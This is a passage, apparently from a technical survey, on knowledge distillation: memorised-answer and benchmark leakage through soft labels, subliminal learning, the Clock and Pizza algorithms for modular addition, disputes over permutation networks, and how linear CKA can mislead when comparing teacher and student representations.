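The experiments agree closely with this calculation. For a student that trains on 80% of the examples, the predicted limits are 1.25 and 2, and Behrens and Zdeborová measured 1.26 and 1.96 in a model with 1,600 weights. At the lower limit, the teacher had memorised random labels for about 2,016 examples. The student trained on about 1,613 of them and got at least 99% of the other 403 right.

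With fewer than d logits, many sets of weights fit the student's data. The method in these experiments picks the set with the smallest norm, which is the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions covered by the student's examples. This partial copy can still score above 55% on held-out data, where chance is 50%.

Leakage becomes easier as the number of possible answers, c, increases. Each soft label provides information about c sets of weights at once, so about d examples are still enough to identify the teacher. But in the experiments, the number of random labels the teacher could memorise grew roughly in proportion to dc/log c.

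A linear student that recovers its teacher's weights also performs exactly the same computation as the teacher. The two models' internals would therefore match perfectly under any comparison, even though the teacher had no algorithm for the student to learn.

A student network with a hidden layer can match its teacher's outputs with different weights, and the teacher's memorised answers can leak to it in two ways. In experiments with 100 classes, some students memorised the soft labels and scored somewhat above chance on held-out examples. With enough data, a student's accuracy on both training and held-out examples jumped to 100% as it began to match the teacher's whole function.

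Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which parts of the soft labels mattered. When they removed every example of one class from the student's data, the student still did well on held-out examples of that class, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s. When they deleted that class's probability from the soft labels of all other examples, held-out accuracy fell sharply. Deleting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each soft label could stop a student from recovering the teacher. They suggest that the common practice of giving students only the teacher's few highest probabilities may also prevent this.

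### When the task does have a rule

Random labels have no rule for a student to find, but on a task that does have a rule, researchers could easily conclude from high held-out accuracy that the student has found it. Behrens and Zdeborová used such a task, modular addition, in which a model adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The teachers were small one-layer transformers trained on 3,830 of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs.

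Networks often memorise their training pairs on this task long before they can answer new ones, a delay called grokking. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training two teachers before they generalised and trained a third until it did. They trained each student on some of its teacher's 3,830 training pairs, then measured held-out accuracy on the rest and clean accuracy on the 8,939 pairs the teacher had never seen.

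At temperature 10, students of the two teachers that had not generalised reached 100% held-out accuracy when they trained on enough of the teacher's pairs. Their clean accuracy rose only to the teacher's level. Held-out accuracy alone would have suggested that these students could add perfectly, although they still failed on pairs outside the teacher's training set.

The result depends strongly on temperature. At temperature 0.1, a teacher with logits of 10, 5 and 0 gives the second answer a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²², so the soft label is practically the same as an ordinary label. These teachers had memorised the right answers, so their students in effect trained on correct labels, and the point at which the teacher stopped training did not affect them. Some students generalised after a long delay and so surpassed their teachers. Others, including those that trained on 70% of the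 teacher's pairs, had too little data to generalise.

At temperature 10, if a student learned the rule for addition from a teacher that had not learned it, the student's predictions would no longer match the teacher's soft labels, and its loss would rise. Students of these teachers did not generalise even after training for five times as long as the teachers had. The high temperature that leaked the memorised answers also kept the students from learning the rule. Raising the temperature without limit would also remove the leak, because all the probabilities would become equal.

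It is harder to say what the teachers themselves had learned. Behrens and Zdeborová point out that a teacher with low clean accuracy may already have learned some of the task's structure. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) supports this. Its networks trained on modular addition with many wrong labels and scored only 0.40%, but idealised networks built from patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. The experiments with random labels avoid this uncertainty because random labels have no structure to learn.

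### Benchmark questions in the teacher's training data

Leakage could also distort published test scores. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) deliberately trained teachers on the test questions of GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. They then distilled the teachers into students using medical exam questions from MedMCQA. One student, a two-layer version of the small language model BERT, scored 73.94% on GPQA without training on any of its questions. The same kind of model scored 25.76%, about chance, after training on ordinary datasets without such a teacher.

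The student did not need to train on similar questions, since it still scored 69.16% when the distillation data came from RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset with much less in common with GPQA. The score fell to 59.39% when the teacher had 12 layers instead of two. It was still 48.5% when the soft labels had only a tenth of the weight in the loss.

Later studies found much smaller effects. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer language models on GPQA questions and distilled them using unrelated text or sequences of numbers. The students' GPQA scores changed by between −0.5 and +6.6 percentage points. One student was also distilled from a control teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. This student scored 1.0 to 5.1 points higher with the benchmark-trained teacher than with the control. The test has 198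 questions, so the gap is two to ten questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences all point towards leakage, but they are too small to establish it.

*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination* reports that leakage was statistically insignificant on six of eight classification benchmarks. On all eight, leakage raised scores less than training directly on the test questions did. Leakage became more significant when the researchers made the test data less like the training data. A large effect is therefore possible but not typical, and researchers need to measure it for their own teacher, student and test.

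### Teachers that have generalised

Soft labels can also help a student learn a rule. In the modular-addition experiments, students of the teacher that had generalised needed little data. One student, trained at a temperature of 10 on 30% of the teacher's pairs (about 1,149, or 9% of all possible pairs), soon generalised to both the held-out pairs and the clean ones.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, tested whether such help extends to a different task. Their teacher, a one-layer transformer, learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of the possible pairs. The students had to learn the same operation modulo 107. Without a teacher, models trained on 25% of the pairs or fewer did not generalise, and those trained on 20% still failed after 30,000 steps. With the teacher, students generalised from both 25% and 20% of the pairs. The 25% threshold for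 models without a teacher is consistent with the failure of students at temperature 0.1 in the earlier experiments, since 70% of that teacher's pairs is only 21% of all pairs.

Memorised answers cannot explain much of this result. Addition gives the same answer under both moduli whenever the sum is below 107, which is true of 5,778 of the 11,449 possible pairs, or about 50%. The teacher had trained on about 35% of pairs, so a student that recovered all the teacher's memorised answers would get only about 18% of the questions right that way. Even perfect addition with modulus 113 would give the right answer to only about half of them. To score well above 50%, a student has to learn something about modulus 107 from its own training data. The proportions are the same for subtraction, where the answers match whenever the first number is at least as large as the second. A separate score for the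 pairs whose answers differ would show directly how well the students had learned the new modulus, but Singh and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

Apart from accuracy, Singh and colleagues measured only the weight norm (the overall size of a model's weights). In students trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the norm kept growing as the students generalised. This is evidence against theories that generalisation requires the norm to shrink, but the norm does not show how a student computes its answers. Singh and colleagues suggest that the teacher passed on useful representations, but they did not compare the models' representations or intervene on them.

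The experiments also lack a control teacher that had not generalised, or one that gave every answer equal probability. Such uninformative teachers can improve students' accuracy in image classification, so some of the benefit here may have come from soft labels in general. The results are good evidence that distillation can help a student generalise from less data, but they don't show whether the student adapted its teacher's algorithm, found another one, or merely got some general help during training.

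### Memorised text

Distillation does not always increase memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student using the same passages, and fine-tuned another model of the student's size on them without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

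| Model | Passages memorised |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.17% |
| Distilled student | 0.07% |

The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the fine-tuned model had not. A student trained on the teacher's text instead of its soft labels memorised 50 such passages. Borkar and colleagues attribute the low rates to the form of the training targets. Ordinary training pushes a model to assign high probability to the exact next token even where it is uncertain, whereas a student that can't match its teacher's confidence can spread its probability over several tokens. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

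This is compatible with the finding that high temperatures leak held-out answers, because Borkar and colleagues mainly measured how well the student recalled passages that it had also trained on. In a further experiment, they took the 706 passages that the student had memorised out of its training data, though the teacher had still trained on them. The new student memorised four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. If the researchers also tested it on the 706 removed passages, none of those leaked in full.

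But exact recall would miss a partial leak. A student that predicted each token correctly with 90% probability would reproduce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues used a more sensitive kind of test, in which they tried to infer whether a particular example was in the training data. They found that distillation alone gives the teacher's training data only limited protection.

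### Learning digits from unrelated outputs

A student can also gain a general skill from soft labels that seem unrelated to it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that played no part in its training. The student started from the same random weights that the teacher had started from, and it was trained only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise.

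The student's ten digit outputs averaged 55.28% accuracy on real digits over 100 runs, ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for chance. All 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so training the student to match the spare outputs also changed those layers in a way that helped it recognise digits. Kitkana and Arora tested this explanation by removing the part of each training step that would also have improved digit recognition. Digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the spare outputs about as well as before.

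Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that compatibility between the teacher's and student's output layers mattered most. The two models did not need to start with the same hidden layers or even have the same architecture. Students with new random hidden layers could still learn to recognise digits if they had enough spare outputs, but their accuracy stayed at chance if the layer that produced the digit outputs was also new.

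Neither model had trained on the test digits, so the 55.28% accuracy did not come from memorised test answers. Yet nothing in the student's training data would have suggested that it could recognise digits. To find out what a student could have learned from its teacher, researchers therefore need to check what the teacher trained on, as well as whether the student's data contains test questions or anything resembling them.

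### Separating leakage from generalisation

To separate the two, researchers can divide the data into three sets before training the teacher, as Behrens and Zdeborová did.

| Set | Teacher trains on it | Student trains on it | Possible reasons for a high student score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes | Memorised labels, leaked answers, a shortcut or an algorithm |
| Held-out | Yes | No | Leaked answers, a shortcut or an algorithm |
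| Clean | No | No | A shortcut or an algorithm |

If researchers assign examples to the sets at random, the held-out and clean questions should be equally difficult on average. A student's held-out accuracy minus its clean accuracy then estimates how much the teacher's exposure to the held-out questions raised the score. If a student has perfect held-out accuracy but the same poor clean accuracy as its teacher, it has probably copied the teacher's function, including the memorised answers.

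Assigning individual examples at random is not enough if some are near-copies of others. In modular addition, 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 have the same answer. If the teacher trains on a random 30% of ordered pairs, about 30% of the clean pairs will appear in reverse order in its training data. A network that memorised its training pairs and ignored the order of the numbers would get all of these right. Both orders should therefore go into the same set. In a language dataset, different wordings of the same question should also be kept together.

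For a language model that has already been trained, researchers can write new questions as the clean set. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would also create a gap between the two scores. A more reliable method, which takes more compute, is to train two teachers that differ only in whether their data included the test questions, and distil both in the same way. Their students answer the same questions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain a gap between their scores.

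## One function, several algorithms: the case of modular addition

Modular addition is useful for comparing algorithms because researchers can test every possible input, and a perfect score on all of them rules out a shortcut. Yet researchers have found several methods of computing the answers inside networks with perfect scores.

### Addition by angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network treats the numbers like hours on a clock face and adds them by adding angles. This method, the Fourier algorithm, has four steps:

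1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, P is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by computing
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
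4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or P, so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the highest possible score.

For example, 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. Step 2 gives

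cos(w(3 + 5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62
sin(w(3 + 5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78.

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of 1. The table shows the scores from step 3 at each of the three distinct frequencies for modulus 7.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
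| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer. Each frequency places different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

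A lookup table for modulus 7 stores its answers in 49 separate entries. The Fourier algorithm gives the same answers, but it reaches the same point, (0.62, 0.78), for all seven pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, including 4 + 4 and 2 + 6. Changing the algorithm's angle for 5 would affect every sum that includes a 5, while changing one entry in the table would affect only one sum.

### Evidence from inside the network

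Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, to see how the network's activity depended on the two numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. Later parts of the network used five of these frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The MLP layer contained the ten quantities that step 2 should produce, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each quantity.

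A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network uses, so they also altered the network and measured the effect on its loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
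| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the cosines and sines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Remove everything from the logits except the waves at the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The network performs slightly better when it keeps only the parts that the algorithm needs, and worse than guessing when those parts are removed. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the algorithm than perfect accuracy would be. The other 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula as closely, so the description is incomplete.

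A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can learn the same identities. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained one to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. When each letter always had the same image, the model relied on four main frequencies and combined them in the products that step 2 requires.

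### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. This is grokking, the delayed generalisation that also appeared in the experiments on leakage from memorising teachers. Judged by test accuracy, the network appears to learn almost nothing useful for thousands of epochs and then suddenly learn to add.

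Knowing the algorithm allowed two further checks on this impression. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the Fourier algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those waves, so it measures how well the network could do from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
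|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network moves from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm even on the training pairs, though its accuracy on those pairs is perfect throughout. Test accuracy stays poor because the memorised answers still interfere with the algorithm on new pairs. Weight decay then removes the memorised answers, since the algorithm fits the data with smaller weights. Networks in these experiments did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

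A low test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has no algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. In its networks, which have no attention, the weights followed the right relationship between angles before the networks could generalise.

To compute restricted and excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the finished network used. Another network may use different ones, so researchers who measured a student's restricted loss with its teacher's frequencies could fail to recognize that the student used the same algorithm.

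### The Clock and the Pizza

Transformers can add with angles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every input position the same weight. Both reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers around circles. The transformer with ordinary attention used the Fourier algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the other used a method they call the Pizza.

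The Clock multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles. The Pizza instead averages the two points on the circle, which gives their midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This doubles the half-angle w(a + b)/2 and removes the ambiguity between opposite ends of the line. A network can easily build absolute values from ReLUs, the simple functions in its MLP that replace negative numbers with zero. The resulting score is

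|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the Pizza's confidence vary between input pairs, for example, across four sums modulo 7 at frequency 1.

| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer, 1 | Pizza's score for the right answer, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and small errors can put it on the wrong line. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its failures depended on the difference between the two numbers.

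They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares a logit's response to small changes in the embedding of a with its response to the same changes in the embedding of b. The Pizza averages the two embeddings, so it responds the same way to changes in either. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

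The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of right answers:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b / spread among all pairs,

where the spread is the standard deviation. It is low if the difference between the two numbers accounts for most of the variation in the logits, as the Pizza's extra factor predicts. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

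Zhong and colleagues also compared the Pizza network's logits with both formulas, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as support for an algorithm the network did not use.

Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp transition between the two algorithms, with some possible hybrids near the boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they used the Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers the team trained had clearly circular embeddings. Many of the others also reached 100% accuracy, with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, but the team left the study of those models' algorithms for later work.

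### When two algorithms count as the same

Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the methods of networks without attention are versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets share only one number.

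This exact method requires a modulus with suitable factors, which a prime such as 59 or 113 does not have. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers whose angles are close together at some frequency. For example, the number 1 and its two nearest neighbors modulo 7 form the set {0, 1, 2} at frequency 1 and {4, 1, 5} at frequency 2. These sets overlap only at 1.

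They also proved that the number of frequencies needed to put the right answer clearly ahead of the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least an even chance that four random frequencies produce a lead of more than 0.4 over every wrong answer. With a single frequency, the lead is 0.0015.

The evidence covers networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to the neurons with simple waves and still got 100% accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all the network types tended to learn frequencies that produced exact cosets.

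*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in geometric terms. A pair of angles corresponds to a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the angle of the sum corresponds to a point on a circle. Under this hypothesis, the networks all approximate the same map from the torus to the circle but use different intermediate representations.

These unifying accounts don't contradict Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract algorithm doesn't specify whether a neural network multiplies or averages, so the Clock and the Pizza both fit it. A description that includes this step distinguishes them, much as more detail distinguishes the two versions of Euclid's method.

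A broad description of an algorithm is useful only if it excludes some correct procedures. The approximate-coset description excludes a lookup table, but "any procedure that returns the right remainder" excludes no correct network. Researchers therefore need to choose the level of description before they compare two models. Otherwise they could make almost any pair match by leaving out the steps that differ.

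### A dispute over permutations

Researchers agree on what the Clock and Pizza networks do but disagree on whether to call it one algorithm. In a task involving permutations, they also disagree on what the network does. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five objects have 120 of them. The task is to find the single permutation equivalent to applying two others in turn, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions.

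Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects, a and b, and concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. Each permutation corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two of these matrices combines their permutations. To test a possible answer c, the algorithm multiplies the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, every object returns to its original place. The trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the number of objects in their original places, so it is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

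The networks use smaller building blocks of these matrices, called irreducible representations. The main one consists of 4 × 4 matrices whose traces are always one lower than those of the full matrices, so it ranks the answers in the same order. In modular addition, the corresponding matrices are rotations with trace 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of this method.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations accounted for almost all of the input embeddings, and the traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But that part accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons, and Chughtai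 and colleagues did not fully explain how ReLUs multiplied the matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from multiplying the signs that mark permutations as even or odd. They concluded that the networks use cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

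To test whether the combined permutation is in the set that moves object 1 to place 5, a neuron can add two numbers. One depends only on where the first permutation moves object 1, and the other only on which place the second permutation moves to place 5. The network has learned values that cancel exactly when these two places are the same. Several neurons together can then signal whether the combined permutation is in the set. With 25 such sets, one for each pair of object and place, the network can identify any permutation.

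Stander and colleagues found this pattern in more than 99% of neurons across 228 networks, 128 of them trained on five objects and 100 on six. In 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, removing the neurons without the pattern did not change accuracy. They also made changes whose effects the coset algorithm predicts:

| Change to the networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the first and second permutations | 1% |
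| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both embeddings | 100% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This makes sense if the neurons test whether two numbers cancel, since the absolute value of their sum is zero only when they cancel, while a ReLU also outputs zero for any negative sum. There is no obvious reason to expect an improvement if the network is multiplying matrices instead.

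Researchers could not settle the dispute from the logits because both algorithms predict almost the same ones. Suppose the right answer orders five objects as 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and a wrong answer orders them as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The two orders agree in three places, so three coset facts are true of both. The trace for this wrong answer is also 3, because counting shared cosets and taking the trace are two ways of computing the same number.

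The interventions were not decisive either. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset algorithm than it seemed, although failing them could have refuted it.

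Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons without fully explaining how the neurons worked together. Their explanation starts from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange within the set. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, and a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The neurons show the coset pattern because they depend on where a permutation sends a vector, and they match a single representation because its matrices rearrange the vectors.

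This also explains why networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The less common one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A good explanation should yield a high guarantee without the program trying all 14,400 questions. Across 100 networks, the program for the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. The program for the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every question. The 0% guarantees are not strong evidence against the coset explanation, since its program may have made overly cautious assumptions. But inspection showed that 45 of the networks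 lacked part of the structure in the new explanation too, even though the average accuracy was 100%. Networks with the same training setup and the same score can therefore differ in mechanism.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated in advance which part of the embedding space a network needs for this task. The smallest suitable part has 16 of the 120 dimensions. Confining the embeddings to those dimensions cut the median number of training steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy from 64,050 to 150. A network confined to information about whether each permutation is even or odd could never get more than one question in 60 right. These experiments do not require studying a finished network first, but they concern only what the embeddings contain. The matrix, coset and vector explanations can all use the same 16 dimensions, so the result does not decide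 between them.

### A student that adds differently

Suppose a teacher uses the Clock algorithm, its student uses the Pizza algorithm, and both answer every question correctly. The student has learned an algorithm for the task, but not its teacher's, unless we describe the algorithms broadly enough to count them as the same one.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use what they know about the teacher's internals to work on the student, for example to monitor or edit it. The student computes midpoints that the teacher does not compute, and its representation of the sum gets weaker as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Compressing the student's weights might cause errors on nearly opposite pairs first, even if the teacher had no such weakness.

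Soft labels contain some information about the algorithm. A Pizza student that used a single frequency could not match a Clock teacher's probabilities exactly, because its confidence would vary with a − b. But a student could learn to imitate its teacher's confidence pattern while computing the sum another way. If it matched a Pizza teacher's soft labels perfectly, its distance irrelevance would be low however it worked, because that measure uses only the logits. To identify a distilled student's algorithm, researchers need evidence beyond the outputs it learned to copy, such as interventions on its intermediate quantities.

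Wadhwa and colleagues report that student models can learn mechanisms aligned with their teachers' when the training loss directly rewards this. Even then, a student may match its teacher's mechanism only in part. Singh and colleagues' student models learned to add modulo 107 from a teacher that added modulo 113, so they could not have reused its angles, which are multiples of 360°/113. They could still have used the Fourier algorithm with multiples of 360°/107, in which case they would share the teacher's formulas but none of its frequencies.

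## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, so many studies compare their internal activity as well as their outputs. A layer's representation of an input is a list of numbers giving each neuron's activity on that input. Researchers can't simply compare the teacher's list with the student's number by number, because the student often has fewer neurons, and even networks of the same size can store the same information in different neurons.

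Similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing relationships between inputs. If the teacher's activity is nearly the same for 23 + 45 and 27 + 45 but very different for a third input, a similarity measure tests whether the student's activity follows the same pattern. One widely used measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019.

### How linear CKA works

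1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activity of one layer in each. This gives a table X for the teacher and a table Y for the student, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.
2. Centre each column by subtracting the neuron's average over all the inputs.
3. Within each model, calculate the similarity between every two inputs by multiplying their rows entry by entry and adding up the products. The results form two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ for the teacher and L = YYᵀ for the student.
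4. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The similarity tables K and L are the same size however many neurons each model has, so CKA can compare a wide teacher with a narrow student. Many papers write CKA as ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if no neuron in one layer is correlated with any neuron in the other, and 1 if the two tables are the same apart from a constant factor.

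Rotating a representation does not change CKA, because the points keep the same similarities to each other. Reordering the neurons therefore has no effect either. CKA also stays the same when all of a layer's activity is scaled equally. Tripling the activity, for example, multiplies every entry in the layer's table by nine, and the division in step 4 cancels this. But CKA does change if one feature grows while the others stay the same.

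Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted combinations of each model's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations, so it ignores the relative sizes of features too. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates how similarly each model represents each pair of inputs, much as CKA does, and then correlates the two tables.

### Two worked examples

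Suppose a teacher's layer represents whether an addition question ends with a question mark, which is irrelevant to the answer, and whether the sum requires carrying. The question-mark feature is −10 or +10, so its variance is 100, while the carry feature is −1 or +1, so its variance is 1. The student's layer has the question-mark feature but not the carry feature.

| Input | Question mark | Carry | Teacher's similarity to "23 + 45" | Student's similarity to "23 + 45" |
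|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | −10 | −1 | 101 | 100 |
| 27 + 45 | −10 | +1 | 99 | 100 |
| 23 + 45? | +10 | −1 | −99 | −100 |
| 27 + 45? | +10 | +1 | −101 | −100 |

The other three inputs give the same numbers in a different order. The products in step 4 add up to 160,000, and the sizes of the tables are 400.02 and 400, so the score is 160,000 / (400.02 × 400) ≈ 0.99995. Yet this layer of the student has exactly the same activity for 23 + 45 and 27 + 45. If later layers receive only this activity, the student must give the same answer to both sums.

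When the features are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to

CKA = Σᵢ sᵢtᵢ / √(Σᵢ sᵢ² × Σᵢ tᵢ²),

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the variances of feature i in the teacher and the student. The variances are squared in the denominator, so the question mark counts 10,000 times as much as the carry. If both features had a variance of 1, the same student would score only 0.71. Even a score of 0.99 is possible when the student lacks a feature with 14% of the variance of the one it shares with the teacher.

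The score can just as easily be low when the two models use the same mechanism. Suppose the teacher's layer represents only the carry, with a variance of 1, and the student's layer represents the same carry plus an unrelated feature with a variance of 10. The score is 1/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10, yet the student's later layers could ignore the extra feature and use the carry exactly as the teacher does.

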